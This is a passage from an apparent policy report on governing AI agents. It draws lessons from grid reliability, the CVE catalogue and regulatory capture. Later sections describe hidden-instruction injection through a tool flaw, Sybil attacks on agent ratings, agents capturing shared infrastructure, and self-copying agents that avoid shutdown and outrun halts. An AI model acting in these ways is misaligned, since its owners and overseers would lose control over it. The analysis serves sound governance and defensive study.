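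NERC identified seven violations of its standards but couldn't penalise any of them. A company that failed an audit didn't have to correct the problem. Many standards were also vague, because NERC's members drafted and voted on them. ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004) quotes the investigators' view that the blackout's causes were "strikingly similar" to those of earlier outages. Companies hadn't reliably learned from one another, despite having had decades to do so. *Large blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) also found no decline in the frequency of large American blackouts between 1984 and 2006.

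The blackout is unusually direct evidence that voluntary effort undersupplies some assurance functions. NERC's budget was about $13 million a year, roughly 0.3 per cent of the lowest estimate of the blackout's cost to the United States. A utility that neglects to trim trees near its lines keeps the savings, while other companies' customers bear most of the cost of a widespread blackout. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force put mandatory standards with penalties first among its 46 recommendations. It also reported some success with milder measures. Many companies in the west had written reliability standards into their contracts for buying power, and companies in the northeast that broke the rules faced growing scrutiny from their peers and the public.

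In 2005, Congress let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) choose one organisation to write and enforce standards, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. FERC chose NERC, and the first standards became compulsory in June 2007. FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to address a problem, but it can't write the standard itself. Canadian provinces apply standards under their own laws. The grid therefore has one main rule-setter, but no single body operates or directs it, and companies still run their own equipment.

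NERC had already been working on a model whose rules did not depend on any particular form of organisation. It listed 16 functions needed to run the grid, such as balancing supply with demand and planning new lines. One company could perform several of them in one region and several companies could share them in another. NERC, as the central authority, would make sure someone was responsible for each function without performing them all itself. It proposed to certify the organisations that performed the four most critical functions and only register those that performed the rest.

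Companies faced real penalties under the new system, and Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout. The investigators of the 2003 blackout had also complained that NERC didn't effectively track whether companies followed earlier recommendations. The governments did a better job of tracking the recommendations from the 2003 investigation. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006) reviewed progress on every one.

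Measuring how much compulsory standards have improved reliability is much harder. Violation counts are not a good guide, because companies had less reason to report their own violations before 2007, better audits find more of them, and new standards create new ways to be in breach. Blackouts are a more meaningful measure, but big ones are rare, and weather, equipment and the mix of power plants have all changed.

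Serious failures have continued. In September 2011 the loss of one line in Arizona started a cascade that cut off about 2.7 million customers in the southwest and Mexico. Federal and NERC investigators found that operators hadn't kept the system ready for a single failure, as the by then compulsory N−1 standard required, and knew too little about conditions in neighbouring areas. In February 2021 power plants and gas supplies froze in Texas, and more than 4.5 million people lost electricity. Ten years earlier, investigators of another freeze had recommended that plants prepare for such weather, but no binding national standard yet required it. A rule-setter can penalise a company for breaking a rule, but it can do much less about a risk that its rules don't yet cover.

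The grid is still the clearest of the three cases for a designated rule-setter. Its participants knew one another, had worked together for decades and agreed on the goal. Those conditions favour voluntary cooperation, yet the participants left known dangers uncorrected. The precedent supports giving one body the power to set and enforce minimum standards, but not to direct every participant's daily operations.

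### One catalogue of software flaws, paid for by one government

The CVE programme has a more modest task than NERC. When a researcher finds a flaw in software, an organisation gives it a unique number, such as CVE-2021-44228, and publishes a short record. Without a shared number, two security companies might warn about the same flaw under different names, and an office that received both warnings would have to work out whether it had one problem or two.

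MITRE, an American non-profit, has run the catalogue since 1999 with money from the US government. Software companies, researchers and others authorised by the programme write most of the records and assign their numbers, each within an agreed area. Hartman's *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* counted 453 of these numbering authorities, and CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) reported more than 500. A software company usually knows its own products best, and this division of work uses that knowledge. The common numbering scheme keeps two organisations from using the same number for different flaws.

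That scheme depended on one contract between MITRE and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. In April 2025 MITRE warned that the contract was about to expire. The catalogue would stay online, but nobody would add new entries after 16 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). CISA extended the contract at the last moment. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* put the contract's value at $57.8 million and the extension at 11 months. Hartman, a senior CISA official, insisted that the agency had never lacked the money and that the problem was contract administration. The distinction mattered little to the catalogue's users, since a delayed renewal could have stopped new records as effectively as a budget cut.

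The scare prompted several alternatives. Some of the catalogue's board members created the CVE Foundation to explore governance that didn't depend on a single government. ENISA was developing a European database, which has since launched, and the security company VulnCheck reserved a block of numbers to issue if the central service stopped. Reserving numbers as a backup takes little work because it continues the existing scheme instead of replacing it.

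Competing numbering schemes would create more work. Matching entries directly between every pair of catalogues takes one table for two catalogues, but ten for five. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* warns that such fragmentation would leave defenders to work out which flaw each alert referred to. It proposes a single global catalogue, with several governments, companies and charities sharing the cost and control, and national or regional programmes providing other services. The European database already builds on CVE numbers, so a global catalogue and regional services can coexist.

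CISA wants to keep its role. In a statement published with its plans for the programme, it argues that private bodies would face conflicts of interest and might put shareholders ahead of national security. This is a stronger argument against handing the catalogue to a company than against sharing it among governments, which is closer to what the Institute proposes.

By early 2026 CISA had made the funding more secure. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that the programme had apparently moved from competing for leftover money to a protected place in the agency's budget. But MITRE refused to show the new contract even to members of the CVE board, which mostly gives advice while MITRE has the final say over operations. Stable funding ended the emergency but did not make MITRE more accountable to the people who rely on the catalogue.

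Legislators planned to make the agency's role more permanent by writing it into the 2027 defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). In August, officials warned that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A legal mandate protects an authority from a lapsed contract, but Congress can't easily rewrite the mandate whenever the technology changes.

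The immediate strain in 2026 came from the number of records. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, counted more than 67,000 new ones by mid-September and reported that AI had helped to drive the increase. CISA published a plan that month to improve the quality of the records. Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on software identifiers, objected that the plan ignored the most important defect, which is that a large and growing share of new records contain no machine-readable name for the affected software. Without that name, an automated system may find a record of a flaw but be unable to determine whether its owner has the faulty program. Hundreds of authorities can record flaws faster than one office could, but somebody still has to make them use a common format.

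A more ambitious American project, Gold Eagle, uses AI to coordinate the response to software flaws. Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the project could help organisations decide what to repair first. That would be a useful addition to a vulnerability catalogue, because listing a flaw doesn't make anybody fix it. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to fix particular flaws, but most businesses and households decide for themselves.

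The CVE programme is evidence for having a single provider of one narrow function, a common numbering scheme. It also shows why that provider needs more than one source of funding and a successor that can take over. It doesn't support centralising the work of finding, describing or fixing flaws in the same body.

### How far the precedents fit agents

Each of these systems governs intermediaries rather than all its users directly. Browser makers supervise dozens of certificate authorities instead of millions of websites, NERC sets standards for companies that serve hundreds of millions of people, and the CVE programme deals with about 500 organisations. An authority for agents would likewise find it easier to supervise the bodies that issue credentials, run marketplaces or list tools than every owner. Moltbook alone had more than 1.5 million agents. But this approach would not cover agents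 that bypass intermediaries, as the family's self-hosted agent can by connecting directly to a tool whose address it already has.

The precedents help less when identities are easy to create. A company can't create a hundred false power stations to gain influence over the grid, because each would need land, equipment and a connection that engineers can inspect. The CVE programme vets the organisations that issue its vulnerability numbers. Website names are easy to get, but the web was never designed to establish how many people are behind them. Web certificates let a shopper return to the same website without an impostor in between. A similar credential could let an agent recognise a merchant it has dealt with before, but it wouldn't reveal that twenty glowing reviews of the merchant came from one person.

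Agents also adapt to rules, whereas electricity flows along paths that grid engineers can calculate in advance, even for a line failure. Suppose an electricity market stopped customers from switching supplier once 10,000 had switched in an hour. Household agents that learned the rule might rush to switch before the limit, as traders may rush to sell before a trading halt, and trigger the stoppage sooner. An authority would therefore have to revise its rules as agents learned them, and a process like NERC's, which the blackout's investigators called lengthy in their 2004 report, might be too slow.

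Software flaws are easier to describe than the behaviour of agents. A CVE record refers to particular versions of a program, and everyone with the same version has the same flaw. An agent's behaviour also depends on its model, instructions, memory and counterparties, so two owners of the same product may see different results. The CVE catalogue is better suited to the tools that agents use, and it already covers some of them. CVE-2025-6514, for example, describes a dangerous flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects agents to remote tool servers. If the comparison tool in the washing-machine purchase had a flaw that let an outsider insert hidden instructions, that flaw could receive a CVE number too. A bad ranking method built in good faith probably couldn't, because it isn't a security flaw.

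Of these precedents, the 2003 blackout best shows how fast a response must be. FirstEnergy's operators had about an hour between the first major line failure and the final cascade, and could have contained the problem in that time by disconnecting some customers. Once the cascade began, only automatic equipment could respond in time. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force therefore recommended wider use of automatic protection, and legal protection for operators who cut off customers under approved guidelines. Owners of agent marketplaces would need similar legal protection before they could safely commit to an automatic pause.

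Québec escaped almost entirely because its grid connects to its neighbours' mainly through equipment that converts the current and doesn't easily pass on sudden disturbances. The same equipment also prevents neighbours from giving instant help when a power plant fails. An office could similarly isolate its agents by delaying tool updates for a day while others found out whether the updates were faulty, but urgent security fixes would also arrive a day late. In either system, the owner can install this protection without waiting for an authority.

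The browser is the part of the web certificate system that would be hardest to reproduce for agents. Almost everybody reaches the web through one of a few browsers, which check certificates automatically on every secure connection. The nearest equivalent for agents is the harness, the software that runs an agent's loop. Its maker could include a list of trusted issuers and withdrawn tools, so that the family's agent would refuse the comparison tool as soon as somebody reported the bad update. But an owner can remove the check from an open-source harness, and no small group of companies yet controls the harnesses that agents use. Payment networks have more control over purchases but none over agents that only exchange messages, and the domain-name system can't stop an agent that works without a domain name.

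Even a universal harness would be effective only where its refusals benefited the owner. People leave a browser's checks switched on because the checks protect them from impostors, and the family would accept a warning about a faulty tool for the same reason. In the electricity price cycle, however, a household that waits a day before switching supplier misses a cheaper price, while most of the benefit of a calmer market goes to everybody else. A utility deciding how much to spend on trimming trees faces much the same problem, and voluntary standards failed there. The web is therefore the better precedent for harms that fall on an agent's own user, and the grid for harms that fall mainly on others.

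## How each arrangement can be captured

Before 2007, the companies that ran the North American grid drafted and voted on their own reliability standards, and many of those standards were vague. Any body that governs AI agents could likewise come to serve some of those it should govern. This is called capture, and people allege it far more often than they prove it.

### What counts as capture

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the classic account of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can give them things they can't easily arrange for themselves, such as subsidies, barriers to new competitors and limits on substitute products. Companies also have more reason than the public to lobby. Suppose a rule about agents costs a million households $10 each and brings five companies $2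 million each. Each company could afford a lobbyist, but reading the rule would take a household more than $10 worth of time.

Later definitions vary in breadth. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who describes capture as the process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". By that definition, a consumer group that persuades a regulator to act has captured it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss use a narrower definition, under which capture occurs only when an industry intentionally acts to shift its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests, and the shift happens repeatedly. Carpenter asks anyone claiming capture to explain what the public interest required, and to give evidence that policy moved away from it and that the industry did something that could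 plausibly have caused the move.

Private bodies govern much of the agent ecosystem, so capture here also includes steering a platform, a registry or a shared protocol. Suppose a directory still lists the faulty comparison tool a week after the first complaint. If its reviewers tested the tool and missed the fault, they made an honest mistake. If two people review 5,000 tools, the directory lacks capacity. If the tool's developer publishes test results that persuade the reviewers to wait, that is legitimate influence, even if the results later prove wrong. Capture is a plausible explanation if the developer helps fund the directory, asks for leniency and repeatedly gets more of it than other developers do.

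Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, in which the regulation still does more good than harm. Evidence that a company has influenced an authority therefore does not by itself justify abolishing that authority.

### Regulators that learn from the companies they regulate

*Law Proofing the Future* gives three reasons to expect capture in AI. The technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than officials do, and a few companies hold much of the money and computing power. Officials who know they don't understand the technology turn to those companies for advice.

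Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on American AI policy. Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials take up, came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and information management in 9. Wei and colleagues accept that industry should take part in policymaking, and use "capture" only when it puts private welfare above public welfare. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules or none, or rules that favoured some goals over others. The interviews record expert opinion and don't measure how often industry influence has changed a rule.

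*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 249 instances of what it calls capture mechanisms. These include lobbying, political donations, retaliation against whistleblowers and jobs at AI companies for former policymakers, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The count also includes violations and contested readings of copyright, privacy and labour law, although breaking a law is different from influencing the regulator that enforces it. The study is good evidence that AI companies use many kinds of pressure, but further work would be needed to show which of them moved policy away from the public interest.

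Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. They analysed 2,664 comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses, and comments from civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. If businesses were overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should have cited the most sources. Tran and colleagues also point out that industry has large advantages over other groups in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

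Professionals, as well as developers, might capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that teachers, lawyers, doctors and others whose income AI threatens could use a central regulator to protect their jobs. For example, estate agents might ask it to ban software agents from negotiating house purchases and call the ban consumer protection.

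### When a company approves its own work

A regulator that lacks staff may let a company check part of its own product. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, did this with the Boeing 737 MAX. Employees paid by Boeing reviewed designs on the FAA's behalf. By November 2016 they were responsible for 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans, according to the US Department of Transportation's inspector general. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

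Official investigations found several kinds of failure, and only some resemble capture. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently, which suggests weak regulatory capacity. Boeing had also made MCAS about four times as powerful late in development. In 2021 it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decided what training other pilots needed, but a regulator can be deceived without being captured.

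The strongest evidence of capture came from a House of Representatives committee in 2020. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did the FAA's checks said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request, including on how to protect the rudder cables from engine debris.

Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who perform the checks, and set penalties for interfering with them. A regulator of agents would probably have to delegate too, because a developer's engineers may be the only people who understand a new agent well enough to test it. The regulator could reduce the danger of capture by approving those engineers itself and letting them report problems without going through their managers.

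### A marketplace that competes with its users

An operator that competes with the people who use its platform can capture the platform from within. Amazon runs a marketplace, sells its own goods there, charges for advertising and offers its own shopping assistant. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity under a federal and a Californian law against computer misuse. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke the site's terms of service.

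In March 2026 a district court banned Perplexity's assistant from Amazon while the case continued, reasoning that customers' permission wasn't enough without Amazon's. The federal appeals court put the ban on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). It overturned the ban on 4 August. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that the court held that the customer, not Perplexity, gains access to Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit has gone back to the district court.

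Amazon objected, plausibly, that the assistant created security risks and that visits by agents forced it to filter out fraudulent advertising views before charging advertisers. Shepparton News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reports Perplexity's reply that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising income because agents "don't have eyeballs". Both companies could be right. A rule that agents must identify themselves would help a marketplace monitor them, but would also help it block agents that reduce its advertising revenue. One useful test would be whether Amazon applies the same rule to its own assistant and to agents from companies that pay it.

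The appeals court's decision weakens one legal argument a platform might use against a rival's agent. It doesn't settle what Amazon may do through its contracts with customers or by technical means.

### Registries that somebody can buy

A registry's operator controls who may enter, what they pay and when they must leave, and can use each of these powers to favour established companies. If the operator requires a $20,000 test for every agent, a developer with a million customers pays 2 cents per customer, while one with a thousand pays $20 per customer. Removal can do even more damage. A developer that earns $10,000 a day from an agent will lose $300,000 if the operator suspends it for a month to investigate a complaint. Because the developer loses this money even if the complaint is false, rivals would soon learn to use complaints against competitors.

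A company can also buy a registry. In June 2019 ICANN removed the limits on what the operator of .org could charge for domain names. That November, the non-profit that controlled the operator agreed to sell it to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Charities and other owners of .org names feared higher prices and less protection against censorship. ICANN rejected the sale in April 2020, after California's attorney general urged it to. A community-run .agent registry would need a similar outside veto or a binding rule against selling it.

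### Who votes at the Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, is home to several of the standards that agents use. They include the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools. OpenAI, one of the foundation's founders, promised that no single company would control the direction of the standard it donated. The Agentic AI Foundation publishes what members pay and what they get:

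| Membership | Dues for existing Linux Foundation members | Part in governance |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limited to eight, all taken) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board |
| Gold | $200,000 | The right to nominate candidates for a shared, elected board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | Participation in working groups; nominations to committees |
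| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and public bodies) | None | No vote and no board seat |

Each Platinum member also appoints one person to the Technical Committee, which sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. The committee's seats all belong to Anthropic (chair), Microsoft (co-chair), Block, OpenAI, Google, Cloudflare, Bloomberg and Amazon Web Services, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's list. These eight companies make up less than 3% of the foundation's membership, which had reached 305 by October 2026, when NIST, the American government's standards agency, had just joined as an Associate (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). As an Associate, NIST can take part in discussions but can't vote.

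Individual projects have their own rules. The Model Context Protocol reserves no seats for companies, and its maintainers serve as individuals. But they have no term limits, and the two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision. Only the Lead Maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, and these changes also need support from two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and approval from a Linux Foundation company. Maintainers still have employers, and Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, links one of the two Lead Maintainers to Anthropic and at least two of the six other Core Maintainers to Anthropic and OpenAI.

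These rules create an opportunity for capture, but they aren't evidence that it has happened. Nobody has to use the foundation's standards, and a developer who dislikes MCP can legally copy and change the code. The Technical Committee's meetings are recorded and open to observers. The eight companies compete, so each has reason to resist a standard that favours one of the others. That rivalry gives less protection against a standard that suits them all. For example, all eight might prefer an identity standard that assumes every agent runs on a commercial cloud service, which would exclude the family's self-hosted agent. The family could use a modified copy of the protocol, but that wouldn't help if merchants' agents all used the original.

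### How agents could capture the systems that judge them

Ecosystems of AI agents can also be captured through the agents themselves, which produce much of the information that others use to judge them. Agents rate tools, review one another's work and set examples that other agents copy. Among the failures that could weaken human oversight, Reid and colleagues include populations of agents capturing shared infrastructure.

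The simplest method is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. Suppose the faulty comparison tool has 200 honest ratings that average 2.5 stars, and its developer adds n false ratings of 5 stars. The new average is

(200 × 2.5 + 5n)/(200 + n).

The developer needs 800 false ratings to raise the average to 4.5. At 5 cents per identity, those ratings cost $40. If each rater had to leave a $50 deposit, which the directory would keep if it detected fraud, the developer would be risking $40,000.

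In "The Sybil Attack" (2002), the computer scientist John Douceur showed that without a logically centralised authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. One of these is that all participants have roughly equal resources. If participants prove their identity by solving a puzzle, for example, a party with a hundred times the computing power of the others can pass as a hundred participants. This is a strong argument for centralising some part of identification. But "logically centralised" describes how identities are issued, not who owns the issuer, so several organisations that share one check for duplicates could meet the requirement.

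An owner can dominate a score without lying. If every agent has one vote, a company with 10,000 genuine agents outvotes 9,999 households with one each. Agents that share a model may also favour the same companies. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some AI systems play down their own creators' controversies more than those of other companies. Agents built on such a model might favour its maker's products when reviewing tools, even if no owner asked them to. This extrapolates from how models describe companies to how agents would rate products.

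Parts of this route are well established. Moltbook had about 88 agents for every human owner that researchers could find. Researchers have also identified about six million suspected fake endorsements on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, and some of these endorsements promoted malware. The evidence on norms comes from laboratory experiments by Ashery and colleagues, in which a committed minority of agents could overturn a convention that the rest of the population had settled on. The size of the minority required varied widely between models. The broadest version of this route is still theoretical. In it, agents gradually take over the scores, directories and norms of a real ecosystem without any owner telling them to. This would also be hard to recognise, because a directory full of tools that agents favour would look much like one full of good tools.

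### Whether many authorities are harder to capture than one

Defenders of polycentric governance argue that a company would have to capture several authorities instead of one. Suppose five bodies vote on a common rule, three votes decide it, and each body has a 10% chance of being under a particular company's influence. If those chances are independent, the company has about a 0.9% chance of controlling a majority, compared with a 10% chance of controlling a single authority.

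The bodies may not be independent, though. Suppose half of each body's 10% risk comes from a funder they all share, giving a 5% chance that the funder sways all five at once. The company's chance of a majority then rises to about 5.1%, which removes most of the benefit of having five bodies. Shared funding is already common among agent standards. MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different developers hand tasks to one another, began at different companies. In August 2026 A2A joined the same foundation as MCP, as A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced. They remain separate projects, but the same eight companies have guaranteed seats on the foundation's board.

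Authorities that rely on the same model can share its bias towards certain parties as well as its mistakes. If five dispute panels used one model to summarise evidence, and its summaries favoured the company that made it, appealing from one panel to another wouldn't help anyone with a complaint against that company.

Small bodies can also be easier to capture. XZ Utils, a free file-compression program that many computers depend on, had a single overworked volunteer maintainer. In 2022 several accounts, which investigators suspect were working together, pressed him to accept help, and he gave more control to a contributor calling himself Jia Tan. In early 2024 that contributor added a hidden way to break into computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it only because remote logins were taking half a second too long. The attackers needed patience and a few fake identities, but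 not the lobbyists, lawyers and public consultation that changing a regulator's rule would probably have required.

Supporters of polycentric governance have replies to all three objections. A small body usually controls less, so an attacker gains less by capturing it, though XZ Utils was dangerous because it combined a tiny staff with enormous reach, and the same could be true of a popular tool directory. Authorities can choose different models, and it is harder for eight competing funders to act together than for one to act. Having several authorities also makes capture easier to expose. Freund could inspect the code and publish a warning without the maintainer's permission, and browser makers could reject DigiNotar's certificates without its consent. A captured regulator that refuses to investigate does less harm if another can open its own case.

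A single authority has some protection against capture because journalists, courts and legislators can watch one large body more easily than dozens of small ones, and because it can afford its own experts. The number of authorities is therefore a poor measure of resistance to capture. Several authorities are safer than one if they have different sources of money, staff and advice, and if one can act when another refuses. Agent standards currently have many participants, but a few companies fund the main foundation, build the leading models and run much of the computing infrastructure.

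### Which safeguard blocks which route

Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding, more transparency, technical expertise inside government and easier access to policymaking for civil society. Each safeguard blocks some routes and leaves others open:

| Safeguard | Route it blocks best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate funding | Threats to withdraw money | Dependence on industry for information and staff |
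| Public logs | Secret favours and unexplained removals | Biased rules that the authority applies openly |
| Appeal | Exclusion of rivals | Leniency, which nobody who benefits will challenge |
| Rotation | Personal ties and permanent control by founders | Successors from the same few companies |
| The right to leave | High fees and unfair terms | Harm to outsiders; standards with no practical alternative |

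Separate funding doesn't have to come from taxpayers. Britain's FCA charges fees that the firms it regulates must legally pay, so a firm that dislikes a decision can't withhold its share. Members of the AAIF pay voluntarily. If one Platinum member left, replacing its dues would take the dues of 70 of the smallest Silver members.

A public log of a registry's decisions would let developers see whether the operator suspended their agents for faults it tolerated in rivals' agents. Researchers could also check the log for a pattern of such decisions, which would distinguish capture from a single mistake. The log would have to include dismissed complaints, because a captured authority does much of its damage by declining to act.

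Appeals are more likely to correct decisions that are too strict than ones that are too lenient, because a developer that loses its registration has every reason to appeal, while one that passes a cursory inspection won't complain. Legislators could also let consumer groups or other affected people appeal against approvals. Competitors would misuse this right, so the appeal body would need a quick way to dismiss weak cases.

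Rotation would address the lack of term limits at MCP, but it would also remove people who know the protocol well. The inspector's successor may need a year to learn what a company can explain in an afternoon, and the inspectorate would depend even more on the company during that year. Staggered terms would reduce this problem, as would a rule that no company may employ more than a quarter of the maintainers.

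The right to leave is the weakest of these protections on its own. In the delegation experiment, centres took most of the gains even though exploited members had to leave at the first opportunity. The right to leave works better alongside a public log, which lets people learn about abuse before they join, and portable credentials, which let an owner take an agent's record to another registry. Neither addition would help outsiders, such as the merchant that lost orders because of the comparison tool.

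## What each arrangement leaves uncovered and how functions can be divided

Even an authority that nobody has captured can't help people it doesn't reach, such as the merchant that lost orders because of the faulty comparison tool. Coverage can have three kinds of gaps, and closing one doesn't close the others.

- **Agents not reached.** The family's self-hosted purchasing agent may have no registration, platform account or certificate.
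- **Interactions not seen.** A payment network may recognise both the family's agent and the merchant, yet see only their payment.
- **Functions nobody performs.** Even if every agent had an identifier and every message left a record, the faulty tool would stay in use if nobody had the power to withdraw it everywhere.

Reid and colleagues call coverage of the agent population "incomplete by construction" where participation is voluntary. A law requiring owners to register would cover more agents, but it wouldn't give the payment network more information about what happened or give anyone the power to halt a failure.

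### Why 80% of agents can mean 64% of interactions

Suppose a registry covers a fraction p of all agents, and agents meet at random. The registry then covers both sides of p² of interactions, one side of 2p(1 − p), and neither side of (1 − p)². If it covers 80% of agents, these shares are 64%, 32% and 4%. To cover both sides of 90% of interactions, it would need about 95% of agents. Full coverage is rarer in longer chains, such as the washing-machine purchase, which involved at least the family's agent, the comparison tool and the merchant's agent. A registry with 80% of each would cover all three in only 51% of such purchases.

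Registering only one of the two agents in an interaction is sometimes enough. If the registered agent does the harm, the victim can trace its owner. But if an unregistered agent cheats a registered one, the victim can't use the registry to find out who owns the cheater.

Real agents don't meet at random. Some are much busier than others, so the share of activity matters more than the share of agents. If the uncovered fifth of agents filled half of all places in interactions, the registry would cover both sides of only 25% of interactions. If they filled 5%, it would cover both sides of about 90%.

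Agents also tend to deal with others like themselves. For example, a payment network's agents go to merchants that accept its tokens. Suppose 80% of agents are covered, and half of all interactions are between agents of the same kind, either both covered or both uncovered, while the rest are random. Compared with fully random pairing, the share of interactions with both sides covered rises from 64% to 72%, but the share with neither side covered triples from 4% to 12%. This sorting helps people inside the arrangement but leaves more interactions that nobody watches. Dishonest owners have a reason to seek out those interactions, which may therefore account for far more than 12% of the harm.

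### What the Moltbook figures count

Coverage is hard to measure because nobody has a reliable count of agents. The best-known figures come from *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz on a database that Moltbook, a social network for agents, had left open. Wiz found 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners.

Wiz associates all the accounts with the owners it counted, so the ratio of owners to accounts, about 1%, isn't the share of agents with an identifiable owner. The number of accounts also doesn't show how many agents were working. Anyone could register millions of accounts with a simple program, and Fortune (2026) quotes Wiz's Gal Nagli as saying that the site couldn't tell an AI agent from "a human with a script".

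Recording an account's owner also did little to show who was using it while the database was open, because an outsider could take control of any account. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes the result as ambiguous attribution. The platform therefore couldn't establish who was acting on its site, despite having complete power over it, but it could repair the fault for everyone at once. Wiz first contacted the site's maintainer on the evening of 31 January 2026, and the last fix was in place just over three hours later.

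### Six functions and four kinds of authority

The table rates the powers that each kind of body commonly has or could acquire without a major change in the law.

| Function | Regulator | Platform | Registry | Voluntary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying agents | Partial: can make owners in its territory register | Strong for its own users | Strong for agents whose owners register | Partial: members only |
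| Admitting agents | Partial: licenses firms more easily than agents | Strong on its own service | Partial: others must refuse unregistered agents | Weak: can turn away members, not strangers |
| Testing agents together | Partial: can compel owners to take part | Partial: agents on its service | None | Partial: willing owners only |
| Monitoring the whole | Weak: reports arrive late | Partial: live view of its own traffic | Weak: sees queries, not conduct | Weak: few owners pool records |
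| Halting a spreading failure | Weak, unless software applies its rules | Strong inside its service, none outside | Partial: others must check for removal | Weak: can warn but not compel |
| Providing redress | Strong if a liable party is within reach | Partial: refunds for its own transactions | Weak: names a defendant | Weak: disputes between members |

Several of these ratings are open to dispute. A regulator's power to halt a failure is rated "weak" even though Britain's FCA can restrict a firm immediately. This is because the FCA must first learn of the problem, and restricting one firm would do little about a tool that dozens of firms in several countries use.

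A registry might deserve a better rating for monitoring if merchants had to query it before every transaction, because its logs would record who dealt with whom across many platforms. They still wouldn't record what the agents did, and the operator would hold data on much of the economy's trade.

The voluntary network's rating for joint testing may be too low. ARIA's arena pays people to find weaknesses, which could reveal more than a compulsory test that owners want to pass with as little effort as possible. The rating remains "partial" because owners don't have to take part or fix the weaknesses that attackers find.

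How well a platform provides redress depends on who seeks it. A chargeback helps the family if its washing machine never arrives, but it doesn't help the merchant that lost the sale.

A regulator and a platform working together could do most of these jobs well within one market. But they would see only part of the ecosystem, and they couldn't stop what happened beyond the platform.

### Agents and people outside every arrangement

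Self-hosted agents are hard to cover even where the law is clear. A regulator has power over a family that hosts its own agent but may not know the agent exists. A shop could provide one entrance for people and another for agents, but Reid and colleagues point out that an undeclared agent can use the one for people. Two families' agents might also trade directly, with no company on either side, a case Reid and colleagues left to future research.

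A foreign owner may be easy to identify but hard for a regulator to enforce rules against. Legislators can require foreign owners to appoint a local representative, as EU data protection law does for many companies abroad. A company that wants European customers will probably comply, but a volunteer who maintains a free comparison tool has little reason to, so the regulator would have to act on the domestic directories and businesses that offer or use the tool.

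Abandoned agents have an owner on record who no longer pays attention, perhaps because the owner has died, gone bankrupt or forgotten about the agent. Credentials that expire quickly are a nuisance for agents meant to run for months, but they can stop an abandoned agent if a person, rather than the agent itself, must approve each renewal.

Agents that copy themselves are the hardest to stop. Reid and colleagues describe how copies might obtain computing power, avoid shutdown and keep running after their owner believes they are gone. If each agent makes one copy a day, one agent becomes 1,024 after ten days. A halt that removes 99% of them leaves about ten, which can pass 1,000 again within a week. Owners can limit the danger beforehand by capping an agent's spending and the number of copies it may run. Once copying has started, the obvious way to stop it is through the companies that rent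 out computers. But Blycha and colleagues, citing research that Anthropic published in October 2026, warn that models may soon be able to copy themselves without a data centre.

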